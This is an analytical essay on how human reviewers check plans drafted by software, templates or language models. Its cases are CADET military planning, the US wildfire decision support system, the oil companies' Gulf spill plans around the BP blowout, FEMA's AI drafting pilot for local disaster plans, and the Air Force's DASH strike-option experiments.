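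Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET saved this time without any loss of quality, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Nine judges each graded four packages, which gives 36 evaluations, or about 18 for each side. With grades this scattered, CADET's plans could have been a full point worse or better than the staffs' plans, and the experiment could easily have missed the difference.

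The appearance of a plan may have mattered more than whether CADET or a staff wrote it. The staffs' plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and, judging from the reported averages, about 5.0 after the researchers tidied them up. This difference could also be due to chance, but it is larger than the one between CADET and the staffs. Language models write tidy prose whether or not the plan is sound, so reviewers have good reason to be wary of polish.

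The judges often disagreed about the same plan. Some strongly disliked CADET's larger and more detailed matrices, apparently because they assumed staff officers had wasted time on the detail.

### What the grades could not show

The judges graded feasibility "as reflected in the synchronization matrix". An experienced officer can spot many problems in a matrix, such as artillery that arrives after the attack it should support, or a reserve with nothing to do. But nobody carried out the plans or ran them through a separate simulation. An officer reading a matrix could not have known that a road was too soft for tanks or that the estimate of enemy strength was out of date.

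Errors in predicting the enemy would also have been hard to find. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that CADET might choose an enemy reaction that was easy to defeat. A competent enemy would avoid it, and a large part of the plan would then be wrong. A judge might suspect this, but could confirm it only through a battle or a wargame against a thinking opponent.

The retired officer's edits are hard to interpret for a different reason. He changed between 2% and 3% of the entries, which could mean that the drafts were very good or that he missed a lot. Checking a plan with 500 actions in 20 minutes leaves 2.4 seconds for each action. The researchers planted no errors, so there is no way to calculate what share of errors he caught.

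They noticed that users had trouble understanding CADET's matrices, even though the format was standard. They suggested that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but poorly for explaining someone else's. An officer who has spent four hours filling in a matrix remembers the reasons behind each entry, but one who receives the same matrix from a program has to reconstruct those reasons before judging whether they are right.

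A second trial, run by an Army battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth and published by Rasch, Kott and Forbus, came closer to real staff work. One team of eight officers planned by hand, and another of eight used CADET and other aids. Kott and colleagues report that the plans were of similar quality and that the team with the software finished much faster. The organisers had worried that the software would make officers plan by the book, but they saw no sign of this. With only one team on each side, it is impossible to separate the effect of the software from the officers' abilities.

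DARPA used CADET in a research programme on future command posts, and two Army battle laboratories built it into their own experimental tools. Kott and colleagues describe routine use in the field as still in the future, and they do not record any unit using CADET in an operation. They name several obstacles. CADET did not yet let officers in different places work on a plan together. Officers also needed a better way to view such detailed plans, and to keep replanning once an operation had begun. The difficulty of viewing plans is largely a problem of checking, because CADET could produce 500 actions in 20 seconds but its designers had not found a good way to show them to the person responsible for them.

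### What fire managers must record

The Wildland Fire Decision Support System did reach everyday use, because the US government requires it. Federal agencies adopted it in 2009. The website combines maps, fire-behaviour models, risk assessments and cost estimates. According to Fillmore and Paveglio (2023), in *Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) for full suppression*, federal policy requires a decision in the system when a fire outgrows the first response, or when managers want to protect some places and let the fire burn elsewhere to benefit the land.

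In the US Forest Service, the responsible official is a line officer, such as a forest supervisor or district ranger. Fire and natural resource specialists advise the line officer and write much of the document. The strategy then goes to the incident commander, who runs the firefighting. *Exploring Adoption Success of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System* (Noble, 2019), a University of Idaho thesis, lists eight parts that every decision must have.

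| Required part | What managers record |
|---|---|
| Planning area | The land that the decision covers |
| Relative risk assessment | What the fire threatens, how likely it is to get there and how much is at stake |
| Organisation assessment | How large and experienced a management team the fire needs |
| Decision approver | Who has the authority to approve the decision |
| Strategic objective | The overall aim, such as keeping the fire as small as possible |
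| Action item | How firefighters will pursue the aim, for example by using trails as barriers |
| Estimated final cost | What the chosen course of action is likely to cost |
| Decision rationale | Why the line officer chose it |

When managers mark the planning area on the map, the software fills in that area's land-management objectives and its known homes, infrastructure and habitats. In principle, managers then study the risks, choose a strategy and pass it to the incident commander. The software also prompts them to review the decision from time to time.

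### Decisions made before the record

Many managers make their decision before they open the system. Noble and Paveglio (2020) found that Forest Service fire managers liked many of its features but saw it mainly as a way to document decisions. The thesis behind that study describes interviews with 42 users, most of them in the Pacific Northwest. One said, "We use it to just basically document the decision we've already come to". The users usually reached a decision by talking to other managers, and working through the software seldom changed it much.

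The main reason was lack of time. A fire could move faster than managers could complete the document, and evacuations or briefings for an incoming team came first. In those cases they talked to the incident commander directly and completed the document later. One manager said conditions might have changed completely by the time the document was ready.

Few people were also skilled at using the software. Interviewees found it complicated and forgot how to use it between fires. The people who knew it best were often fire staff, who had other work to do during a fire. Adding more analysis to the system would not have helped much if the only person who could operate it was out on the fire line.

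The firefighting sometimes differed from the written decision. A line officer might not pass the decision on, a management team might ignore it, or the wind might change. Interviewees also said that residents and elected officials pressured managers towards a different strategy from the one in the system.

Noble quotes an internal review of decisions from 2014, which found most objectives so general that they "could apply to any fire in the country". An approver learns very little from such an objective about whether anyone has thought about the particular fire.

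Managers did catch some omissions by using the system to check whether they had forgotten anything. One recalled finding "a value at risk I didn't think of", and managers said such a discovery could change their strategy. They also found the system useful when several agencies shared responsibility for a fire and could work through the decision together, with the software projected on a screen. These benefits were most likely on small, remote fires or during a lull on a large one, when managers had time to change their minds.

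Other interviews produced similar findings. Fillmore and Paveglio spoke to 46 users in the Forest Service's Southwestern Region, who considered the system efficient for sharing information and documenting their reasons but also reported gaps in technical skill. For *Wildfire decision support tools* (2020), Rapp, Rabung and colleagues interviewed 27 wildfire specialists and concluded that managers use weather and fire-behaviour models but do not let them determine their decisions. According to Fillmore and Paveglio's summary of that work, managers often used the models to confirm their intuition instead of to compare alternatives.

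The studies relied on people's accounts of their own work and did not compare fire outcomes, so they don't prove that the managers decided badly. One experienced manager told Noble that good people who know the area will get most of the way to the system's answer by instinct. That may well be true of ordinary fires, but the interviews can't show how often instinct failed on unusual ones or how often the software would have helped.

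### Where each tool left the human check

DART added up thousands of loads and compared them with the capacity of ships and ports, which is the part of checking that people do worst. People still had to find out whether the start date was realistic and what the units would actually bring. As the simulations got faster, that work became a larger share of the total. But some of it applies to many plans at once. If a staff compares five deployments that all assume the same start date, one telephone call can settle whether that date is realistic for all five. A staff that wants to test more options can therefore save time by listing the assumptions those options share and checking them first.

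With CADET, officers edited plans instead of writing them. Twenty minutes of editing replaced the old staff work, some of which had also served as a check on the plan. At 0.4 person-hours a plan, the effort that once produced a single plan would be enough to edit 40. Somebody would then have to choose among them without having worked through any of them in detail. The blind grading suggests that CADET's plans looked about as good as the staffs' plans to an experienced reader, which makes the bad ones harder to spot.

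Fire managers using the wildfire system made the decision almost entirely themselves. They had usually decided before they saw the software's analysis, so automation bias was not much of a danger. Some pilots in the diversion study also decided first, but they saw the software's choice in time to change their minds, unlike fire managers who filled in the system after giving their orders.

The resulting record could still look complete, with all eight parts filled in and an approver's name attached. An agency could check whether the system informs decisions by comparing the time of each approval with the time crews received their orders. It could also count how often managers changed their strategy while working through the document.

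## Emergency plans that passed government review: BP's oil spill plan and local disaster plans

An organisation can file a plan that covers everything the rules require, get it approved, and still be unable to carry it out. BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico was one example. It predates language models, but its writers could also produce text with little effort by reusing a template. American towns and counties also submit disaster plans for federal approval, and in 2024 the government tried out a language model that drafted parts of them.

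### What BP promised

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well began to leak oil into the Gulf. BP had filed a spill response plan with the government the year before. Good Morning America reported that the plan was 582 pages long. In it, BP said it could handle 250,000 barrels of oil a day in its worst case, a blowout at an exploratory well.

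Eight weeks after the explosion, oil was fouling beaches and coating pelicans. New estimates put the leak at about 40,000 barrels a day, less than a sixth of what BP had said it could handle. A congressman cited the 40,000-barrel estimate at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, published as *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2010). The committee had asked BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell for their Gulf response plans, and each company had sent more than 500 pages.

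A single contractor, The Response Group, had written all five plans. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said the covers were different colours but 90% of the content was identical. He did not explain how his staff had measured this. Four discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. The passage presumably came from a plan for colder waters. Three gave a phone number for the same wildlife expert, Peter Lutz, who had died in 2005.

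These mistakes would have done little harm in a real spill, because crews would not have spent time looking for walruses. But anyone who knew the Gulf could have spotted them, so they give some idea of how closely the reviewers read, much as deliberately planted errors would. They can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because the approved plans would no longer contain any mistakes that reviewers caught, and because the four walrus passages are one mistake that the contractor copied.

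The section on stopping an underwater blowout was a more serious weakness. If BP could not shut off a well, it would activate its response plan and "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation". ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips had the same passage. Shell gave the committee no such section, but said it would use methods that had already failed on BP's well. BP's sentence contains nothing false, and BP could certainly have done what it describes, but it leaves the planning until after the blowout. A reviewer who checks only whether the plan covers blowouts will find that it does.

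The length of the plans did not show how substantive they were either. Bart Stupak, another member of the committee, counted 40 pages on dealing with the media in ExxonMobil's plan, including 13 draft press releases. The plan had nine pages on removing oil and five on protecting wildlife and other resources.

Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans* (2010) reported that the committee's Democrats had compared the five plans and that the other companies disputed their conclusion. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the hearing that his company would have drilled the well differently and had a better response plan. According to Courthouse News, he also conceded that the industry was "not well equipped" for major spills. Joe Barton, a senior Republican who defended the companies' expertise, agreed that a 500-page cookie-cutter document was not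 a solution. He thought the real plan had been to hope that the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well, would work.

### Five plans and one stock of equipment

Companies that drill in the same waters and hire the same clean-up firms should probably respond to a spill in similar ways, so similar plans are not bad in themselves. A contractor who finds a mistake in the template can also correct it for every client.

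The five companies also relied on the same equipment supplier, the Marine Spill Response Corporation, and on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant (a chemical that breaks up oil) stored in Kiln, Mississippi. Sharing makes sense if spills are rare and only one company has a spill at a time, but a reviewer who reads one plan at a time could count the same stock five times. DART's simulations looked for this kind of conflict at ports. During the BP spill, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's ocean agency, told Congress that the government could not have handled a second spill at the same time.

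The weaknesses in the plans called for quite different checks, and reading the plan more slowly would have exposed only some of them.

| Weakness | A check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Walruses among the Gulf's wildlife | A reader who knows the Gulf |
| A dead scientist as a contact | A call to the number |
| The same text in five plans | A side-by-side comparison |
| The same dispersant in several plans | A list of the equipment that all the plans rely on |
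| No method for stopping a blowout | A question about which experts would come and what they would use |
| Capacity for 250,000 barrels a day | An inspection and a test of the equipment |

Software could now do the first three checks in minutes. A language model reading the list of animals would very likely flag the walruses, and one with web search might find that the scientist had died. Software could also extract equipment lists from hundreds of plans and look for items that appear more than once. It could not determine from the documents whether the skimming boats existed or how much oil they could collect in rough water.

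### Who reviewed the spill plans

The National Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama set up after the explosion, examined how the government had reviewed companies' oil spill plans. A company needed approval from only one agency, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, which also leased out the seabed for drilling. Its regulations specified what a plan had to include, such as how to calculate the volume of a worst-case spill, where the oil would go and how the company would respond.

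The agency did not generally ask other parts of the government to comment, and it shared only a few of the Gulf plans with its own environmental staff or with outside agencies such as NOAA and the Coast Guard. The public could not comment on a plan before approval or read it afterwards, so a marine biologist in Louisiana had no way to see BP's list of animals.

The review also lacked independence, because the analysis that companies had to include in their plans was based on the agency's own models of the risk and effects of a spill. Other agencies used the same models in their environmental reviews, and the Commission found that errors and gaps carried over from one document to the next as a result. A second reviewer using the same model would probably have agreed with the first, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation even if the model was wrong.

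Reviewers had little reason from experience to become stricter. Barton told the hearing that there had been no major accident in federal waters for 50 years. He was wrong, as Doris Matsui of California pointed out by recalling the 1969 platform blowout off her state's coast, but several decades had still passed without a comparable blowout in American waters. This differs from the low-prevalence effect because the flaws may have been common. The committee's Democrats judged all five plans inadequate, but blowouts large enough to reveal the flaws were rare, so an official could have regularly approved inadequate plans for a whole career without finding out.

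The Commission concluded that the response capacity described in the industry's plans did not exist. It recommended that Interior verify whether companies could do what they had written and ensure its reviewers had enough technical expertise. It also wanted the Coast Guard, the Environmental Protection Agency and NOAA to review and approve the plans, and the public to be able to comment. It recommended that the oil industry pay fees to fund the government's environmental research and regulatory reviews.

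Reviewers from different agencies would notice different errors. NOAA's staff would surely have removed the walruses from BP's list of local wildlife, and the Coast Guard knows a good deal about how boats perform in bad weather. But each extra agency takes time, and one that receives hundreds of plans without extra staff may approve them as quickly as the first agency did. The Commission's proposal to charge fees matters because the money could pay for more staff.

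Some members of Congress doubted that more rules would solve the problem. Michael Burgess, a Republican from Texas, quoted two women whose husbands had died on the rig and who wanted the government to enforce the safety rules it already had. The women were talking about safety on the rig, but a similar argument applies to spill plans, because requiring a company to describe its equipment achieves little unless somebody checks that the company has it.

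### Exercises without warning

The most direct way to check a spill plan is an unannounced exercise, in which a regulator gives the company a spill scenario and sees how it responds. The company has to reach the people named in its plan, assemble its response team and, in some exercises, send out equipment. A regulator could have found the mistake in BP's plan by asking the company to phone its wildlife expert.

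In 2010, federal regulations already allowed the Minerals Management Service to start such exercises unannounced, and required companies to practise parts of their plans every year and the whole plan every three years. Companies had to deploy each type of equipment, but not every individual item. BP's plan therefore passed through a system that already required exercises. A drill that tests whether people answer their phones, or whether one skimmer works, cannot show that a company can collect 250,000 barrels a day.

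Interior's later changes put more weight on showing that the equipment was available. In November 2010 the department told companies drilling in deep water that it would examine whether they could obtain and deploy equipment to contain a blowout. A new agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, took over reviewing spill plans in 2011. In 2012 it had the industry carry out a full-scale exercise in the Gulf, which included lowering a capping stack, a heavy device that seals a blown-out well, to the seabed. The template had offered only a team of experts for this part of the response.

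A regulator can learn a good deal about a whole plan by checking a few of its claims at random. Suppose a plan makes 200 checkable claims, such as that a boat is at a certain dock or that a firm has agreed to supply crews. If 20 of them are false, a regulator who checks 20 at random, a tenth of the total, has an 89% chance of finding at least one false claim. Finding one should be enough to send the plan back for a thorough check.

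The same method is poor at finding a single serious mistake. If only one of the 200 claims is false, 20 random checks have a 10% chance of finding it. Random checks are a good way to detect that nobody did the work behind a plan, but to find one wrong assumption in a careful plan, the regulator has to choose what to check, starting with the claims that most of the response depends on.

Exercises also have limits that better scheduling would not remove. Regulators cannot pour thousands of barrels of oil into the sea to see how much the boats recover. They have good reasons not to hold exercises in storms, although a real spill may happen in one. And an exercise takes days of work from people who have other jobs, so a regulator can read far more plans than it can test.

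### How FEMA reviews local disaster plans

A local hazard mitigation plan describes how a community will reduce damage from future floods, fires, earthquakes and other natural hazards, for example by raising houses or enlarging storm drains. Unlike an evacuation plan, it covers years of work. Section 322 of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, is the legal basis for these plans, and FEMA sets the detailed requirements by regulation. A community must identify its hazards, choose actions to reduce losses, and set up a process for carrying them out.

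A local government without an approved disaster plan cannot receive money from several FEMA programmes, two of which had more than $3 billion to distribute in the 2023 financial year, according to FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*. A small town may therefore care more about getting approval than about the plan itself.

The state's emergency office reviews the plan first, then sends it to one of FEMA's regional offices. Under FEMA's regulations, the regional office should finish its review within 45 days whenever possible. Reviewers use a checklist based on the regulations to note where the plan addresses each requirement and whether it does so adequately. They can also describe the plan's strengths and suggest improvements, but a community can gain approval without following the suggestions. Communities must update their plans every five years.

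Most items on such a checklist concern what the document contains. A reviewer in a regional office can see that a county has described its flood risk and explained how residents took part, but will find it much harder to tell whether the flood map is out of date or whether any residents attended the public meeting.

Planning researchers have graded approved plans in more detail. In 2014, Ward Lyles, Philip Berke and Gavin Smith compared local plans from six states. In this kind of research, trained readers score each plan against a long list of items, such as clear goals, facts about local hazards and arrangements for carrying out the actions. The plans varied in quality, though all had to meet the same federal requirements, and many made little use of land-use measures such as keeping new houses out of flood-prone areas. These scores show differences between plans that the review checklist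 treats alike. But the readers also work from the document, so a false statement about the local drainage system could still earn points.

Chrissy Caggiano has written and reviewed mitigation plans for 15 years. In *What's the Future of Hazard Mitigation?*, an interview with DeAngelis for the American Planning Association, she says land use is central to the work because long-term risk often depends on where and how people build. In her experience, plans are stronger and easier to act on when a professional planner leads the process. She would like "fewer mitigation plans and more mitigation planning", with less effort going into meeting requirements.

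### Why cheap text weakens a checklist

When writing takes effort, a complete plan is some evidence that a community has done the planning it describes. A county whose officials never met to discuss flooding would struggle to write twenty convincing pages about its flood strategy. Templates weaken this evidence, and language models weaken it further because they can produce a plausible paragraph for every required item.

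Suppose that 50 of 100 plans are solid, with real work behind them, and the other 50 are hollow. Before AI drafting, 45 of the solid plans and 15 of the hollow ones pass the checklist, so 75% of the 60 approved plans are solid. If every community then uses a language model to draft its plan and all 100 pass, only 50% of the approved plans are solid, the same share as before review.

The reviewers in this example are still careful and have as much time as before. Doubling their number would not help if they kept asking the same questions. This problem needs a different remedy from the long queue that left reviewers with 12 minutes for each plan. Reviewers need to ask for something hard to produce without doing the work, such as a signed agreement with a bus company or a conversation with the official responsible for the storm drains.

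AI-written plans could also make copied mistakes harder to notice. The House committee's staff could see that the oil companies had used the same sentences. But a language model might give five counties the same wrong assumption about how fast a river rises, worded differently in each plan. A simple comparison of the text would not reveal the mistake, so reviewers would have to compare the plans' assumptions.

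### FEMA tries AI drafting

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, ran three AI pilots in 2024. Together they were to cost about $5 million, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*. FEMA's pilot was the Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities. FEMA wanted to make mitigation plans less work to write, so that communities could spend more time consulting the public and choosing what to do.

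FEMA worked with communities in two of its regions, which it chose because their communities differed and were at various stages of planning. Local staff received online training in how the tools worked, how to write instructions for them and what their limitations were. The tools drew on public FEMA documents and existing mitigation plans. FEMA also intended communities to add information about their population and environment so that the drafts would suit local needs.

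Approved plans are useful examples for a model because they show what an acceptable plan looks like, but they also contain whatever mistakes the reviewers missed. Four of the five oil companies' spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico mentioned walruses, which don't live there, and a model trained on those plans could have repeated the error. Local data can correct some of these mistakes, provided that somebody who knows the area reads the result.

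FEMA described data checks and "human-in-the-loop" processes to keep the text accurate, but did not specify who would do the checking. The checker could be a county planner who knows the area well, a consultant in another state, or an official who looks over the draft before a deadline. The experiments in which online users edited an AI agent's plans give little reason to expect these arrangements to work equally well.

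In October 2024, DHS announced that it had tested all three pilots and learned about the tools' effects and limitations, according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024). DHS's finding from FEMA's pilot was that helping users understand AI and getting their feedback was "an important first step" towards using it in any existing process, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*. That finding is about the tool's users and doesn't cover how often the drafts were wrong, how many mistakes the communities caught, or whether the finished plans were better than the ones the communities would have written themselves.

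In January 2025, DHS (2025) published a playbook for state and local governments with case studies and recommendations from the pilots. It is unclear whether any community still uses FEMA's tool.

There appears to be no documented case of an AI error in an adopted emergency plan, but this is only slightly reassuring. The public learned about the walruses because a disaster led Congress to ask for the plans, and most local plans never get that kind of attention. Even if someone finds a mistake, it may be impossible to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it.

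AI drafting is also less likely to overwhelm FEMA's reviewers with plans than to overwhelm a military headquarters with options. A community needs only one approved plan every five years, however quickly it can write one. Easier drafting may bring in towns that previously had no plan, which is a benefit, and some plans may get longer. But the number of communities limits the number of plans, while a commander can keep asking for more strike options.

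The number of reviewers is less certain. DeAngelis says that responsibility for hazard mitigation is moving away from the federal government and that FEMA's role is in doubt. States can already apply to approve local plans themselves. Caggiano named California, Iowa, Florida and Massachusetts among the states that have done this kind of work well for decades, while others are only starting. She argued that states need money and help to build their staff before they take over. Without that support, some would have to review plans without enough staff, just as their towns start to submit more polished drafts.

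### What a checklist review still achieves

A defender of FEMA's review could reply that it was meant to ensure that plans meet a minimum standard, not to prove that they will work. A county that has to list its hazards may notice one it had ignored, and it can't leave every job unassigned if it has to name someone responsible for each action. Federal reviewers also know less about a town than its residents do, so it is reasonable for them to check that the town has considered the right questions and leave most of the answers to local judgement.

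This is a good defence as long as everyone understands what the approval means. It weakens when a governor or grant officer treats the approval as proof that the county is ready. BP's approved plan was dangerous partly because it let people believe a large spill was under control.

Planning also has value apart from the document, because the people who take part learn what they and others will have to do. The response to the BP spill offers some evidence for this. The National Oil Spill Commission found that career emergency staff in state governments had taken part extensively in spill planning, but that state and local elected officials had not. In a spill, the federal government directs the response, as the official plans already specified. Many elected officials misunderstood their role because they were used to hurricane response, in which the federal government supports states and towns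 without controlling their operations. Some states set up competing structures that made the spill response less efficient.

If most of the value comes from taking part in the planning, an AI draft could either help or hurt. A planner who no longer has to write up thirty years of storm records might spend the time meeting with residents, which is what FEMA hoped for. A town that only wants to qualify for grants could have AI write the whole plan and hold no meetings. The two plans might look much the same to a reviewer in a regional office, but the reviewer could probably tell them apart within an hour by calling three of the people named in each plan and asking what they had agreed to do.

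## The US Air Force's DASH experiments with AI-drafted strike options

In the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), experiments that began in 2025, software drafted about 300 options for each of some 20 military problems in an hour. FEMA's reviewers, by comparison, receive one plan from each community every five years. The Air Force has published figures on how fast the software worked and how many of its options were sound, but much less on how well people checked them.

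### How a sprint works

Each sprint lasts about two weeks and takes place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, so that companies without access to secret networks can join. Crews of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, first work through a simulated combat scenario with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then write a program to help with one kind of decision, and the crews try it in similar scenarios.

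The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 such decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The first sprint, in April 2025, covered what a crew could do about something on the battlefield, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. The schedule in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) gave developers about six days to write their programs.

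Four companies and an Air Force team took part. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reported that the crews' average decision time fell to one-seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews did alone and produced three times as many valid options, with errors "on par with human error".

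If the error rate stayed the same, tripling the number of valid options also tripled the number of bad ones. The crews always used the new tools second, after practising on a similar scenario, which weakens the comparison. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could hide a modest difference in errors.

The Air Force wants software to write recommendations and first drafts while officers make the decisions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. How safe this is depends partly on whether the officers notice a bad draft.

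### Two accounts of DASH-2

In July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools to match weapons to targets. The software had to rank the available ways of destroying a target. One battle manager described an option that needed weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. Crews also had to consider the weather and the risk to civilians.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the sprints, described the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, making the software about 400 times faster per option. But Claude said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle.

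In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the weather was cloudy. He expected later versions to account for such conditions, since two weeks was too little time for developers to build in checks. He still thought a person would have to confirm that each option was viable.

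The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more positive. It reported that the software was about as accurate as people and that, in one case, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Both accounts can be true, because people also propose options that would not work. If 30% of options are unworkable whether people or software draft them, a staff that drafts three options will produce about one bad option, and software that drafts ten will produce about three. The Air Force did not publish the crews' own error rate for DASH-2, so it is impossible to say what error rate "on par" meant.

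The speed figures are less consistent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster, but Claude's times imply that they produced a set of options 120 times faster. The officials may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task. By either figure, the software could draft options much faster than anyone could check them.

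Some errors occurred because the software lacked information. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron hosting the sprints, said that some experiments gave inaccurate results because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables. A person would consider the weather automatically, but a reviewer could catch such an error only by knowing the weather and how it affected the weapon.

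Checking suggestions is harder when they involve unfamiliar equipment. The scenario included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do it without putting an aircrew in danger. He valued software that suggested options he would not have thought of, but said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. A crew may therefore be least able to check the suggestions that add most to its own ideas.

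### Checking 6,000 options

Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in one hour. Reviewing 6,000 options at one minute each would take 100 hours, so by the capacity formula, 100 reviewers would be needed to keep up with one company's tool. A minute is very little time to judge a combination of weapons, aircraft and data links. If 70% of the 6,000 options were valid, 1,800 would be invalid.

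Reviewers don't have to check every option, because a bad one does no harm unless someone carries it out. Ohlund said the software could rank its recommendations by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the current situation. If reviewers check only the top three options for each problem, they have 60 to check. At five minutes each, that is five hours of work, which five reviewers could finish in the hour the software takes to draft the options.

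This makes the work feasible, but people then see only 1% of the options, and the result depends heavily on how the software chose them. Suppose each option on the shortlist has a 70% chance of being valid. If the errors are unrelated, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the three is valid. If all three share the same weakness, that chance is only 70%, and about six of the 20 problems would have no valid option on the shortlist.

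A ranking can also push bad options to the top. Suppose an infrared weapon is closer to the target than a radar-guided one and more likely to hit it in clear weather. Software without weather data will rank the infrared weapon first even on a cloudy day, and may rank similar weapons second and third. The same ranking would work well in clear weather, but under cloud that shortlist would be worse than three options picked at random, and comparing its options would not reveal the problem.

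One advantage of shared errors is that fixing their cause removes many of them at once. An adjustment that raises validity from 70% to more than 90% removes over two-thirds of the bad options. In a batch of 6,000, that would be at least 1,200, far more than a crew could find by reading options one at a time. So reviewers should probably spend some of their five hours asking why an option failed and checking which facts the ranking used. They could also read a few options the software left off the shortlist, to see whether it is discarding good ones.

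### The best tool against the crews in DASH-3

The third sprint, in September 2025, required complete courses of action, including routes, timing, fuel and supporting forces. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, and seven teams built tools. The problems included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

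Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced its recommendations in under a minute, while people typically needed about 19 minutes. Ninety-seven percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options people produced.

This is a much better result for the software than DASH-2, but it compares the best of several tools with the crews as a whole. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores, so a commander who bought one of those could not expect 97%. Luck also usually explains some of the best tool's lead in a single experiment.

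The crews also worked under difficult conditions, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems involving several military services, under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews were used to real, classified performance data but had to work with unclassified approximations.

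The crews and the software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapon statistics. Unlike the software, the crews forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. But the company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. Some of the 97% is therefore due to careful human preparation. In a real operation, someone would have to keep doing that work as new information arrived.

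Weather was again a gap, because the simulation could not fully include it. The organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output from the AI. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out plans that use a real weapon in the wrong conditions, such as the infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

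The Air Force has not published how many options it scored, who judged them, what counted as valid or whether the judges knew which options came from software. In the CADET experiment, the researchers disguised the plans so that officers could not tell which came from software. The number of options affects how precise the score is. A tool with 29 valid options out of 30 would score 97%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to nearly 100%. With 970 valid options out of 1,000, the uncertainty would be about one percentage point either way.

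### When better drafts make up for weaker checks

Even with these doubts, DASH-3 supports a serious argument against worrying too much about weaker checks. If software drafts better options than people do, a commander who checks the software's options quickly may end up with a better plan than one who reviews the staff's options carefully.

The table applies the hypothetical catch rates from the earlier illustration (86% for a two-hour check and 18% for a 12-minute one) to validity rates based on the DASH results. It assumes that reviewers never reject a valid option. The third row uses the DASH-2 tool's 70% validity rate for crews as well, on the assumption that the official claim of equal accuracy is correct.

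| Who drafted the options | Valid before review | Catch rate | Flawed, as a share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews in DASH-3 | 48% | 86% | 13% |
| Best tool in DASH-3 | 97% | 18% | 2% |
| Crews as accurate as the DASH-2 tool | 70% | 86% | 6% |
| DASH-2 tool before the adjustment | 70% | 18% | 26% |
| DASH-2 tool after the adjustment | 90% | 18% | 8% |

The DASH-3 scores make the argument very strong. Even if nobody checked the best tool's options, only 3% would be flawed. To match that with the crews' options, reviewers would have to catch about 97% of the flawed ones. The low-prevalence effect would probably make reviewers miss more of the software's rare errors, but on these figures that would hardly matter, because missing every error would raise the flawed share only from 2% to 3%.

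The result reverses if the software is no better than the crews. Careful review of the crews' options leaves 6% flawed, and hasty review of the tool's options leaves 26%. The adjustment brings that down to 8%, which is still higher than 6%. About 93% of the tool's options would have to be valid for it to break even. A couple of two-week experiments with simplified data and simulated weather can't show whether a tool would reach that level in a war.

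The percentages also give every flawed option the same weight, whether it wastes fuel or hits an occupied building. A commander could reasonably accept light checks on refuelling plans but want a full check before a strike near civilians. The Air Force has not published separate figures for serious errors, so readers can't tell whether the best tool made fewer of them.

A tool that scored well could also get worse later. If the enemy starts jamming a sensor or the weather data stop arriving, a tool whose options were 97% valid might fall to 70% while drafting just as quickly and looking just as convincing. Reviewers could detect this by thoroughly checking a small random sample. If they checked 20 options, found every flaw in them and raised the alarm when three or more were bad, they would have a 96% chance of noticing a fall to 70% and a 2% chance of a false alarm while the tool was still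 at 97%. For a very good tool, this may be a better use of an expert's time than a quick look at every option.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three kinds of decision from the 2025 sprints in a larger experiment called MASH. Software from one company recommended what to do about a target, software from a second matched weapons to it, and software from a third drafted full courses of action. A program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

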